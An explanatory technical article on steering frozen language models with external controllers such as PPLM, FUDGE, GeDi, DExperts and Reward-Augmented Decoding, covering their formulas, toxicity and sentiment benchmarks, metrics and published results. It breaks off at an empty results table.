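# Steering a frozen language model with an external reward-driven controller

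## A frozen language model and an outside controller

Steering a language model means pushing its text towards some property, such as a positive tone or the absence of insults. The usual way is to train the model further, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. An alternative is to freeze the weights and use a controller, a much smaller program outside the model. The controller prompts the frozen model, called the base model, or scores, reweights or selects its output, so that the finished text earns a higher reward. Researchers have tested such controllers mainly on avoiding toxic language and controlling sentiment.

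### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each draw therefore affects every later one. If the program draws "all", for example, the model next assigns 0.77 to "the" and 0.17 to "your".

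The network's direct output is a list of logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

Because the softmax exponentiates logits, adding a number δ to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e^δ. In the example, adding 1 to the logit of "the" raises its probability from 0.33 to 0.57 and lowers that of "all" from 0.44 to 0.28. Many controllers do little more than choose which numbers to add to which tokens' logits.

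A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the very unlikely ones together have enough probability that sampling one occasionally spoils a text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. In the example, k = 2 leaves "all" at 0.57 and "the" at 0.43. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total p, so p = 0.9 removes only "that". Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, "all" would come up about 95% of the time.

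These cut-offs also matter for steering. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses the base model's probabilities to remove the tail before the controller acts. The controller can then reorder the remaining candidates, but it cannot restore a token to which the base model gave a very low probability.

### Why steer from outside

Many organisations have to leave a language model frozen because they can reach it only through an API, a service that accepts requests and returns output. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that such users can neither inspect the model's weights nor compute the gradients that ordinary training uses to adjust them. Even when the weights are available, fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) may cost too much for a very large model.

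Fine-tuning has drawbacks even when it is affordable. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, note that it can harm performance on text unlike the new training data, and that work done on one model does not carry over to the next. An outside controller can be reused on other models. Deng and Raffel used a single toxicity scorer, built on GPT-2 Small, to steer both GPT-2 Large and LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, trained a small model to steer GPT-2, attached it unchanged to GPT-3, and found that it reduced toxicity there too. Their adapter, however, works only with base models that share its vocabulary.

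A simpler option is to ask the model for the desired output. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this by prompting Llama 3.1 8B to write at one of three reading levels. A judge model assigned the intended level only 37% of the time, close to chance. But this version of Llama had no instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, so an ordinary chat assistant would probably do better.

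### Reward, reward models and reinforcement learning

A reward is a number that measures how well a text meets the goal. For detoxification, it might be one minus a toxicity score. An existing scoring service can supply the number, or developers can train a reward model to predict it. Deng and Raffel built their reward model by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The model estimates the toxicity rating of any text, finished or unfinished.

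Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its outputs. The program generates text, receives the reward, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, repeating this cycle many times. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. Developers normally apply the method to the language model's own weights, but when the base model is frozen, only the controller's parameters can change. Some controllers are instead trained on labelled examples, and a few need no training.

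Chasing reward without restraint ruins the text, because the most "positive" output may be a string of compliments that ignores the prompt. The standard remedy is a penalty for straying from the base model. Cohen and colleagues start from this objective, here written with β for control strength:

maximise E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

Here r(y) is the reward of a text y, p is the base model's distribution over texts, and q is the steered distribution. E is the average over texts drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over the same texts, and it is zero when q and p are the same. The best q multiplies each text's original probability by exp(β · r(y)) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a base model continues a prompt positively 20% of the time, and a positive text earns a reward of 1 and any other text 0. With β = 2, the ideal steered model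 is positive 65% of the time. The positive texts keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

This ideal is hard to reach one token at a time. The exact correction to each logit depends on the prompt and the text so far, and computing it would require averaging over every possible continuation. Every practical controller therefore approximates the correction, and how well it can do so depends partly on what it can observe and change.

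### Four levels of access

A controller with access to the **full next-token distribution** can change the logits or probabilities at each step before a token is drawn, a procedure called weighted decoding. Its changes can depend on all the text written so far. The controller can be very simple. An and colleagues count how often each token appears in, say, polite and impolite text, and store the results in a table. Among the base model's top candidates, they then add a constant to the logits of the tokens that score highest in the table.

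Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities for the top few tokens, and some accept a logit bias, a list of numbers to add to chosen tokens' logits. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 in 2021, its API returned the top 100 log-probabilities, so they reweighted those 100 tokens and sampled from them. Cohen and colleagues instead learn one list of biases and apply it at every step. This takes little computation, but the biases don't change with context, so a penalty on a word applies in every sentence. Commercial providers have varied what they allow over time.

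**Input embeddings.** Inside the model, each token of the prompt first becomes an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A controller that can supply these vectors directly can make changes to a prompt too small for any change of wording. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, do this with a method called TIDE. It generates a continuation from the prompt's embeddings X and obtains a toxicity score Φ(X). It then adds random noise U to the embeddings, scores the new continuation, and repeats this N times. The average

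g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

estimates the direction in which toxicity rises, with μ setting the size of the noise. TIDE moves the embeddings a short way in the opposite direction and starts again, stopping once the score falls below 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, 16 noisy copies per round were enough.

On 1,199 especially difficult prompts, with three continuations each, TIDE reduced the share of prompts that led GPT-2 Large to at least one toxic continuation from 64% to 0.3%. The altered embeddings still decoded to exactly the original words. The 0.3% is less remarkable than it looks, because TIDE keeps going until the continuation passes the same test, with the same scorer, that is later used to grade it. But TIDE also did better than competing methods at similar fluency when a different toxicity classifier graded the output. Embedding access is hard to rank against logit access.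 TIDE doesn't use the model's output probabilities, but anyone who can feed vectors into a model is usually running it on their own machines and could read the logits too.

A controller with text-only access sends a prompt and reads the reply. It can sample several replies and keep the best, or improve the prompt. *RLPrompt* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to choose a prompt token by token, learning only from the reward for the resulting output. *InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has an open model write instructions for a closed one such as ChatGPT. It scores the closed model's performance and uses the scores to adjust the input vector that the open model turns into instructions.

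Activation steering, by contrast, edits the hidden states that pass between a model's layers, so it needs what *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) calls white-box access. It needs this access even when the reward comes from a black-box external scorer, as in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), where the controller adds its vectors to the last hidden state before the logits.

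### The two benchmark tasks

The detoxification task comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, drawing equal numbers from four bands of toxicity as scored by Google Jigsaw's Perspective API. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and are calibrated as probabilities.

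Most later work follows the setup used by Liu and colleagues. They drew 10,000 prompts that score as non-toxic, to imitate a user who gets abuse without asking for it, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Their base model, GPT-2 Large, has 774 million parameters and no safety training. It is tiny by present standards, and success on it is weak evidence that a method would work on a modern assistant.

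For sentiment control, the same team collected 100,000 prompts from OpenWebText, had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and ran a sentiment classifier on the continuations. They kept 2,500 "negative" prompts with 25 negative continuations, 2,500 "positive" prompts with 24 or 25 positive continuations, and 5,000 "neutral" prompts with 12 or 13 positive continuations. The task is to steer negative prompts towards positive text and positive prompts towards negative text. The neutral prompts provide an easier test in both directions.

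These labels describe how GPT-2 Large behaves and may not hold for another model. By construction, GPT-2 Large is positive 0% of the time on its own negative prompts. *From Black Box to Controller* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an activation-steering study that still uses both tasks, reports that an unsteered Gemma 2B model was positive 41% of the time on negative prompts, though under a different classifier.

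### What the metrics measure

**Average maximum toxicity** is the highest Perspective toxicity score among the 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scores 0.527. The metric depends heavily on the number of continuations sampled. When Gehman and colleagues generated text from the smaller GPT-2 without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. Results from three continuations, as in the TIDE experiments, are therefore not comparable to results from 25.

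**Toxicity probability**, which some papers call the toxic rate, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It is 0.520 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, but the share of individual continuations that are toxic can be much lower. If each continuation independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, about 53% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

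**Positive rate** is the percentage of continuations that a sentiment classifier labels positive, averaged over prompts. The usual classifier was trained on movie reviews. Both this score and Perspective's score have known biases.

**Perplexity** stands in for fluency. A larger reference model, usually GPT-2 XL, reads the continuation and assigns a probability to each of its n tokens given the text before it:

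perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | preceding text))

A perplexity of 25 means the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity is considered more fluent, although dull or repetitive text also scores low. A few garbled outputs can dominate the average perplexity, as Liu and colleagues observed in one of the methods they tested.

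Perplexities from different papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report 25.45 for unsteered GPT-2 Large on the toxicity prompts. Lu and colleagues report 11.31 alongside identical toxicity scores, and Saglam and Kalogerias get 4.13 on harder prompts at a low temperature. In its own paper, the large version of DExperts raises perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41. Lu and colleagues list the same 32.41 beside a baseline of 11.31, which makes the loss of fluency look three times as large.

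**Distinct-n** measures variety by counting the different sequences of n words in the continuations and dividing by the length of the text. For example, "very very very good" has a distinct-1 of 0.5 because it has two different words out of four. GPT-2 Large scores 0.58 for single words and 0.85 for both pairs and triples. The measure helps detect a controller that answers every prompt with the same cheerful sentence, which would have a perfect positive rate and quite possibly a low perplexity. Chen, Sun and their co-authors caution that perplexity and distinct-n, even together, do not establish that a text is coherent or true.

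## GeDi and DExperts, which compare two small language models

The best-known early controllers for frozen language models learned from labelled examples rather than a reward. Their central idea, later reused in reward-driven controllers, was to multiply the base model's probabilities by an estimate of how well the text fits the goal.

### PPLM and Bayes' rule

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, combined a frozen GPT-2 with a small attribute model, which estimates how likely a text is to have some property, such as a positive tone. Their method, PPLM, starts from Bayes' rule:

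P(text | attribute) = P(text) · P(attribute | text) / P(attribute)

The denominator is the same for every text, so

P(text | attribute) ∝ P(text) · P(attribute | text)

The base model supplies the first factor, and the attribute model supplies the second. Their product is the ideal steered distribution described earlier, with β = 1 and log P(attribute | text) as the reward.

The formula ranks whole texts, but a language model generates one token at a time. PPLM handles this by changing the activations the base model has stored for earlier tokens. At each step, it computes the gradient of the attribute probability with respect to those activations and shifts them in the direction that raises the probability. After three to ten shifts, it recomputes the next-token probabilities and samples a token. A KL penalty and a blend with the original distribution keep the text coherent.

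PPLM's attribute model can be as small as a list of words or a classifier with about a thousand parameters. But gradients must pass back through the base model, so PPLM needs the model's weights and activations and cannot work through an API. It is also very slow, and it did little to reduce toxicity when Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Large.

### Bayes' rule one token at a time

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, applied the same rule to single tokens, which removes the need for gradients. Write x_<t for the text so far, x_t for a candidate next token, x_≤t for the two together, and a for the attribute. Then

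P(x_t | x_<t, a) = P(x_t | x_<t) · P(a | x_≤t) / P(a | x_<t)

The denominator is again the same for every candidate token, so the controller can multiply each token's original probability by P(a | x_≤t) and rescale the results to sum to 1. This is the usual justification for weighted decoding, which needs only output probabilities from the base model.

P(a | x_≤t) is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given how it begins. Yang and Klein estimate it with a classifier trained on unfinished texts, each labelled by whether the complete text had the attribute. In one experiment, the steered model had to complete rhyming couplets in exactly ten syllables. Given a first line ending in "fear", it ended the second with "That's pretty clear". Without "pretty", "clear" would still have rhymed, but it would have been the eighth syllable instead of the tenth.

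If the classifier were perfect, this procedure would sample exactly from P(text | attribute). But it requires a lot of computation, because an ordinary classifier has to process the text once for each candidate token, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most probable tokens.

### GeDi: one model under two codes

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021) found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) on labelled texts, each preceded by a code such as "clean" or "dirty". This produces a class-conditional language model, whose next-token predictions depend on the code.

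During generation, GeDi runs this model twice on the same text, once under the desired code c and once under the opposite code c̄. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule then turns the two lists into a class probability for every candidate:

P(c | x_≤t) = P(x_≤t | c) / [P(x_≤t | c) + P(x_≤t | c̄)]

The formula has no term for how common each class is, because Krause and colleagues trained on equal amounts of both. In a long text, the evidence from earlier tokens builds up until the candidates' class probabilities are all close to 0 or all close to 1, and so barely differ. To prevent this, Krause and colleagues raise each text probability to the power 1/t, where t is the number of tokens. They then multiply the base model's probability by the class probability raised to a power ω, which sets the control strength, and filter out tokens with low class probabilities.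 Liu and colleagues used the recommended ω of 30 in their comparison, far above the value of 1 that Bayes' rule prescribes.

Comparing two codes also reduces the influence of the small model's training topic. A model fine-tuned on positive film reviews learns to write about films as well as to sound positive. When Krause and colleagues had such a model continue the openings of book chapters by itself, annotators thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews. When the same model guided GPT-2 XL through GeDi, the figure was below 5%. Words typical of all film reviews are about equally likely under both codes, so their probabilities cancel out in the comparison.

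### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

DExperts skips the classification. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two separate language models, an "expert" on desirable text and an "anti-expert" on undesirable text. At each step they add the difference between the two models' logits, z⁺ and z⁻, to the base model's logits z:

steered logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

After the softmax, this multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales. The number α is the control strength.

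DExperts is closer to GeDi than it looks. By Bayes' rule, P⁺/P⁻ is proportional to the odds that the text belongs to the desirable class once the candidate token is added. GeDi multiplies the base model's token probability by the probability of that class, while DExperts multiplies it by the corresponding odds. The difference shows up among tokens that fit the goal well, because class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly the same multiplier, but the odds are 99 and 999.

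For detoxification, Liu and colleagues trained the expert on 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on 160,000 that at least half had marked as toxic. They set α to 2.0. For sentiment, they used just under 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative film reviews, and set α to 3.2 to steer towards positive text and −3.2 to steer towards negative. The same change of sign would make a detoxifier generate abusive text, a risk they acknowledge.

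Much of the effect comes from the contrast between the two models. Text sampled directly from the non-toxic expert had an average maximum toxicity of 0.485, not much better than the 0.527 of plain GPT-2 Large. Steering the base model with both the expert and the anti-expert lowered this to 0.314. The anti-expert achieved most of this reduction alone. With the base model in place of the expert, toxicity was 0.352, but perplexity rose to 52. For sentiment, steering away from negative text with the anti-expert alone made only 4% of continuations of negative prompts positive, compared with 36% when both models were used.

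The two small models need little data. With about 650 comments and three minutes of training on one GPU, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did.

### A three-token example

Suppose the text so far is "The party was" and the base model is choosing among three words. The positive and negative models' probabilities below come from a toy illustration by Krause and colleagues. The base model's probabilities are made up, and this example ignores any evidence from earlier tokens.

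| Next token | Base model | Positive model | Negative model | Class probability | After GeDi (ω = 1) | After DExperts (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| awful | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

GeDi gives "amazing" a class probability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. It multiplies the base probabilities by the class probabilities, which gives 0.18, 0.06 and 0.10, and then divides these products by their sum, 0.34, to get the steered probabilities.

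For DExperts, the ratios of positive to negative probability are 9 for "amazing", 1/9 for "awful" and 1 for "cinematic". In logits, this means adding about 2.2 to "amazing", subtracting about 2.2 from "awful" and leaving "cinematic" unchanged. Multiplying the base probabilities by the ratios gives 1.8, 0.067 and 0.2, and dividing these by their sum gives the last column.

"Cinematic" is the most likely of the three words under both small models because both were trained on film reviews. Sampling directly from the positive model would therefore favour the word, even though it is a strange way to describe a party. GeDi and DExperts compare the two models, so neither favours the word just because it is common in reviews.

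### Results on toxicity and sentiment

Perspective's toxicity scores drift over time, so Deng and Raffel used it to rescore the older methods' outputs in mid-2023. They did not remeasure perplexity. *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) is a better source for perplexity. It evaluated the same methods separately and got almost identical toxicity scores.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity listed by Deng and Raffel | Perplexity listed by Pozzobon and colleagues |
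|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 | 24.66 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 0.240 | 32.58 | 32.58 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 0.055 | 60.03 | 48.12 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 0.021 | 32.41 | 27.15 |

With 25 continuations per prompt, the unsteered model produced at least one toxic continuation for about one prompt in four. GeDi reduced this to about one prompt in 18, and DExperts to about one in 48.

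Deng and Raffel's perplexity column has the mismatched 11.31 baseline described earlier, which they took from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). In Pozzobon and colleagues' results, DExperts raises perplexity by about 10% and GeDi roughly doubles it. In the original evaluation, DExperts raises it by 27% and GeDi more than doubles it. By either set of figures, DExperts removes more toxicity than GeDi and loses less fluency.

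Human raters also found the steered text less toxic, though for DExperts the difference was smaller than the automatic scores suggest. In Liu and colleagues' study, raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. Krause and colleagues used prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and their annotators judged 49% of GPT-2 XL's continuations toxic, compared with 16% with GeDi.

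GeDi was much less effective when the prompt was toxic. In another test, Krause and colleagues generated ten continuations for each prompt. GPT-2 XL produced at least one toxic continuation for 98% of toxic prompts, compared with 89% when GeDi was used. The standard benchmark doesn't reveal this weakness because its 10,000 prompts are non-toxic.

The sentiment results, which Deng and Raffel took from the earlier papers, follow the same order. The numbers are positive rates, so higher is better in the first two columns and lower is better in the last two.

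| Method | Negative prompts, steered positive | Neutral prompts, steered positive | Positive prompts, steered negative | Neutral prompts, steered negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| PPLM | 9% | 53% | 90% | 39% |
| GeDi | 27% | 86% | 40% | 9% |
| DExperts | 36% | 94% | 36% | 4% |

Both GeDi and DExperts handle neutral prompts easily. But when the prompt is negative, even DExperts leaves almost two thirds of the continuations negative. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse.

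Deng and Raffel list DExperts' perplexity in this experiment as 25.83 when steering towards positive text, as Lu and colleagues did before them, but the original DExperts paper reports 45.83. The lower number is almost certainly a copying error. Plain GPT-2 scored 29.28 in the original table, so positive steering raised perplexity by more than half.

### Steering GPT-3 through an API

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, which returned only the top 100 log-probabilities. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because the two differ by a constant that the softmax cancels.

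For each token, the program sends the text so far to the API and receives the 100 candidates. It runs the expert and anti-expert locally, adds α times their difference to the candidates' log-probabilities, rescales and draws a token. It then sends the longer text back. The program can never choose a token outside the top 100, but this matters little, since DExperts already discards the unlikely tail. The repeated requests are a bigger inconvenience, because the API can no longer generate a whole passage in one request.

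The steering worked about as well as on GPT-2. With an expert and anti-expert fine-tuned from GPT-2 Large, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293 and toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, by the 2021 scores. Krause and colleagues applied GeDi to the much larger GPT-3 davinci, again with prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Annotators judged 57% of the unsteered continuations toxic and 21% of the steered ones, while fluency fell from 4.32 to 4.23 out of 5.

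Later work extended the DExperts formula to models with restricted access or different vocabularies. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-3.5, using only the top five log-probabilities, to improve the model's answers about recent events. The formula normally requires all three models to share a vocabulary, since it adds their logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions over bytes, the smaller units that make up tokens. With this method, a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different model family.

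### Imitation without a reward

The small models in GeDi and DExperts learn by predicting the next token of labelled text. Training never adjusts the controller based on scores of the text it steers. In an earlier version of *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) added a second training objective for classifying texts correctly. But those texts also came from the labelled dataset, so the model still received no feedback on its steering.

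Bayes' rule uses the probability that the *base model's* continuation will end up toxic, but GeDi and DExperts estimate this probability from how human-written comments turned out. A GPT-2 continuation of a news sentence may develop quite differently. For their couplets, Yang and Klein avoided this problem by training their classifiers on ten million samples from the base model.

Two-class training also discards information. Liu and colleagues left out every comment that some annotators, but fewer than half, had marked as toxic, so their models were not trained on these borderline cases. A reward can give such a comment an intermediate score, such as 0.7. A developer who has a scoring function but no labelled examples would first have to use it to sort a large collection of text into two classes.

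A reward can still enter indirectly, through the choice of expert. In 2024, Liu and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter chat version as expert and the plain 7-billion version as anti-expert. Meta had trained the chat model partly by reinforcement learning from human ratings. On a test that prompts the model to continue a list of hateful statements, toxic output fell from 67% to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 10% to 32%, though the 70-billion chat model, which was trained directly, reached 52%. The reward was used to train the small chat model on its own answers, and nobody optimised the combined system for it.

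## Reward-Augmented Decoding, which scores each candidate token

Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel published in 2023, is also a form of weighted decoding, but its controller is a reward model instead of a pair of language models. RAD adds each likely next token to the text, scores the result with the reward model, and makes high-scoring tokens more probable.

### The algorithm

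RAD repeats the same steps for every token:

1. The base model processes the text so far and returns its logits. RAD keeps the k highest, usually 20 or 50, and discards all other tokens.
2. RAD appends each of the k tokens to the text. This gives k candidate texts that differ only in their last token.
3. The reward model scores each candidate text from 0 to 1.
4. RAD multiplies each score by the control strength β and adds the result to the token's logit.
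5. The softmax turns the k new logits into probabilities that sum to 1.
6. RAD draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

If z is the list of the k logits and ρ the list of their rewards, the steered probabilities are

softmax(z + βρ)

Like DExperts, RAD can in principle steer a model through an API that returns enough log-probabilities.

The formula multiplies each token's original probability by e^(βρ) and rescales. Because the reward ρ lies between 0 and 1, the odds between two candidates can change by a factor of at most e^β (about 7.4 at β = 2). GeDi has no such limit, because the class probability in its formula can be arbitrarily close to zero.

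### An example with three candidates

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", the goal is a positive tone, and k is 3. The logits and rewards below are made up.

| Next token | Logit | Reward | Unsteered | β = 2 | β = 10 | β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| delicious | 1 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| warm | 0 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

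At β = 2, RAD adds 0.2 to the logit of "cold", 1.8 to "delicious" and 1.6 to "warm". The new logits are 2.2, 2.8 and 1.6, so "delicious" overtakes "cold". At β = 10 they are 3, 10 and 8, and the probability of "cold" is less than one in a thousand. The probability of "warm" rises at first and then falls, because strong control favours the single best candidate over one that is nearly as good.

A negative β reverses the steering. At β = −2, RAD subtracts what it previously added, and the probability of "cold" rises to 0.90. Replacing every reward ρ with 1 − ρ and keeping β positive has the same effect, since β(1 − ρ) equals β − βρ and the softmax cancels the constant β. One sentiment model can therefore steer towards either positive or negative text. Detoxification requires this reversal because the reward model predicts toxicity and RAD has to favour low scores.

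Only the differences between rewards affect the probabilities. If the prompt is rude, all k candidate texts may score 0.3 higher, and the probabilities stay the same. This is also why Deng and Raffel could use β = 50 for toxicity without ruining the text. In the soup example, β = 50 would give "delicious" 99.8% of the probability. But two harmless continuations of a news sentence might differ in toxicity by only 0.01, which would change their odds by a factor of 1.6.

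The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. IBM's steering toolkit includes a reimplementation, *RAD*, that rescales the rewards at every step so that the lowest of the k scores becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose three candidates have toxicity scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. In the original method, β = 50 changes the odds between the first and the last by about 11%. In IBM's version, it changes them by a factor of e^50, which all but decides between the two even though their scores barely differ. A β that works well in the original method can therefore be far too strong in IBM's version.

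### Training a reward model on unfinished texts

Deng and Raffel built their reward models from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They replaced its output layer, which normally returns a logit for every token in the vocabulary, with one that returns a score. They chose a model that processes text strictly from left to right so that it can reuse its computation for the text that all k candidates share.

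During generation, the reward model has to score texts that break off in the middle of a sentence. If it had learned only from complete comments, its scores for such fragments could be almost arbitrary. Deng and Raffel therefore trained it to predict the label of the complete text from every prefix, meaning the first token, the first two tokens, and so on up to the whole text. For a text of l tokens with label r, the loss is

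loss = Σ t · (s_t − r)² / (1 + 2 + … + l), where the sum runs from t = 1 to l

Here s_t is the model's prediction after t tokens. The factor t gives more weight to errors on later prefixes, because the opening words of a comment are a poor guide to its label. In a four-token text, the four predictions have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Many comments share the same opening. Suppose the training data contain "You are such a good friend" with a toxicity label of 0 and "You are such a pathetic liar" with a label of 0.9. No single prediction for the prefix "You are such a" can match both labels. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, show that the prediction with the lowest loss is the weighted average of the labels, here 0.45. The reward model thus learns a value function, which estimates the label of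 the full text from its prefix. Adding "good" lowers the estimate and adding "pathetic" raises it, and RAD uses that difference to choose between them.

The average gives more weight to short comments. A four-token prefix accounts for 4/28 of the loss on a seven-token comment but 4/210 of the loss on a twenty-token one, so the short comment's label counts 7.5 times as much. As with GeDi and DExperts, the average reflects how people continued the text, and the base model might continue it differently.

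Even a perfect estimate of the average reward would not give the ideal correction. Suppose β = 10 and one candidate token always leads to texts with a reward of 0.5, while another leads equally often to a reward of 0 or 1. Both have an average reward of 0.5, so RAD adds 5 to both logits. The ideal steered distribution, which multiplies each finished text's probability by e^(βr), would require adding the logarithm of the average of e^(βr), which is 5 for the first token but 9.3 for the second. The second token is the better choice because steering at later steps can still favor the endings with a reward of 1. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the reward models then in use select sub-optimal extensions of unfinished texts. It proposes training the reward model explicitly to choose the token with the highest reward at each step.

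### The training data

For toxicity, Deng and Raffel used comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition. According to *civil comments*, a copy of the same data, the comments come from news sites, and each label is the fraction of annotators who considered the comment toxic. A comment that three of ten annotators marked as toxic has a label of 0.3, so RAD can learn from the borderline comments that DExperts leaves out.

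The reward model also predicts six related labels, including insults, threats and attacks on a person's identity, but RAD uses only the general toxicity score to steer. The reward model's mean squared error on held-out comments was 0.0147, so its predictions were typically off by about 0.12. That is large compared with the score differences that matter at β = 50. But the candidates share every token except the last, so much of the error is probably common to all of them and cancels out.

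Deng and Raffel trained their sentiment reward model first on Amazon Polarity, a set of 3.6 million product reviews labeled by star rating. One or two stars count as negative, four or five count as positive, and three-star reviews are left out. They then continued training on SST-2, a smaller set of sentences from film reviews. All these labels are either 0 or 1, so an intermediate score reflects uncertainty about the rest of the text rather than a mildly positive opinion.

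### Results on toxicity

Deng and Raffel compared RAD with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Quark, an alternative by Lu, Welleck and colleagues. Both methods train GPT-2 Large itself, with Perspective's toxicity score as the reward. RAD's row is for k = 20 and β = 50.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 |
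| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| RAD | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 |

With RAD, about one prompt in 71 led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Troshin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 and found the same rate, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.184 and a perplexity of 12.09.

RAD's lead over PPO and Quark is doubtful, though. Deng and Raffel's 2023 rescoring left out these two methods, and they copied the scores from 2022 instead. They did so because both methods train against Perspective, so a new version of Perspective would have produced a different trained model. The newer version is more lenient on this kind of text, and lowered plain GPT-2 Large's score from 0.527 to 0.384. If Quark's score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 0.14, well below RAD's 0.183. RAD can also reach that level, but only with a larger β and some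 further loss of fluency.

The fluency comparison with DExperts has a different flaw. RAD chose among 20 candidate tokens, while Liu and colleagues ran DExperts with nucleus sampling, which often leaves many more. A shorter list of candidates lowers perplexity even without steering, which probably explains part of the gap between DExperts' perplexity of 32.41 and RAD's 13.06. At the weak setting of β = 10, RAD's perplexity was 12.54 with 20 candidates and 16.86 with 50, while toxicity barely changed. Troshin and colleagues made a fairer comparison on 1,000 prompts, in which DExperts and a faster variant of RAD both chose among the top 20 tokens. The RAD variant still had less toxicity at a given perplexity, so its advantage appears to be real, though smaller than in the original comparison.

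RAD makes toxic text less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one of Troshin and colleagues' examples, the prompt quotes an attacker's text message and breaks off after "If I". With their variant of RAD at β = 50, the worst of 25 continuations was still a death threat, which Perspective scored at 0.89. At β = 300, the worst continuation scored 0.24.

### Results on sentiment

For sentiment, the corresponding setting is k = 20 and β = 30. The table again gives positive rates, so lower is better when steering towards negative text. Deng and Raffel used the same reward model in both directions.

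| Method | Negative prompts, steered positive | Neutral prompts, steered positive | Perplexity | Positive prompts, steered negative | Neutral prompts, steered negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
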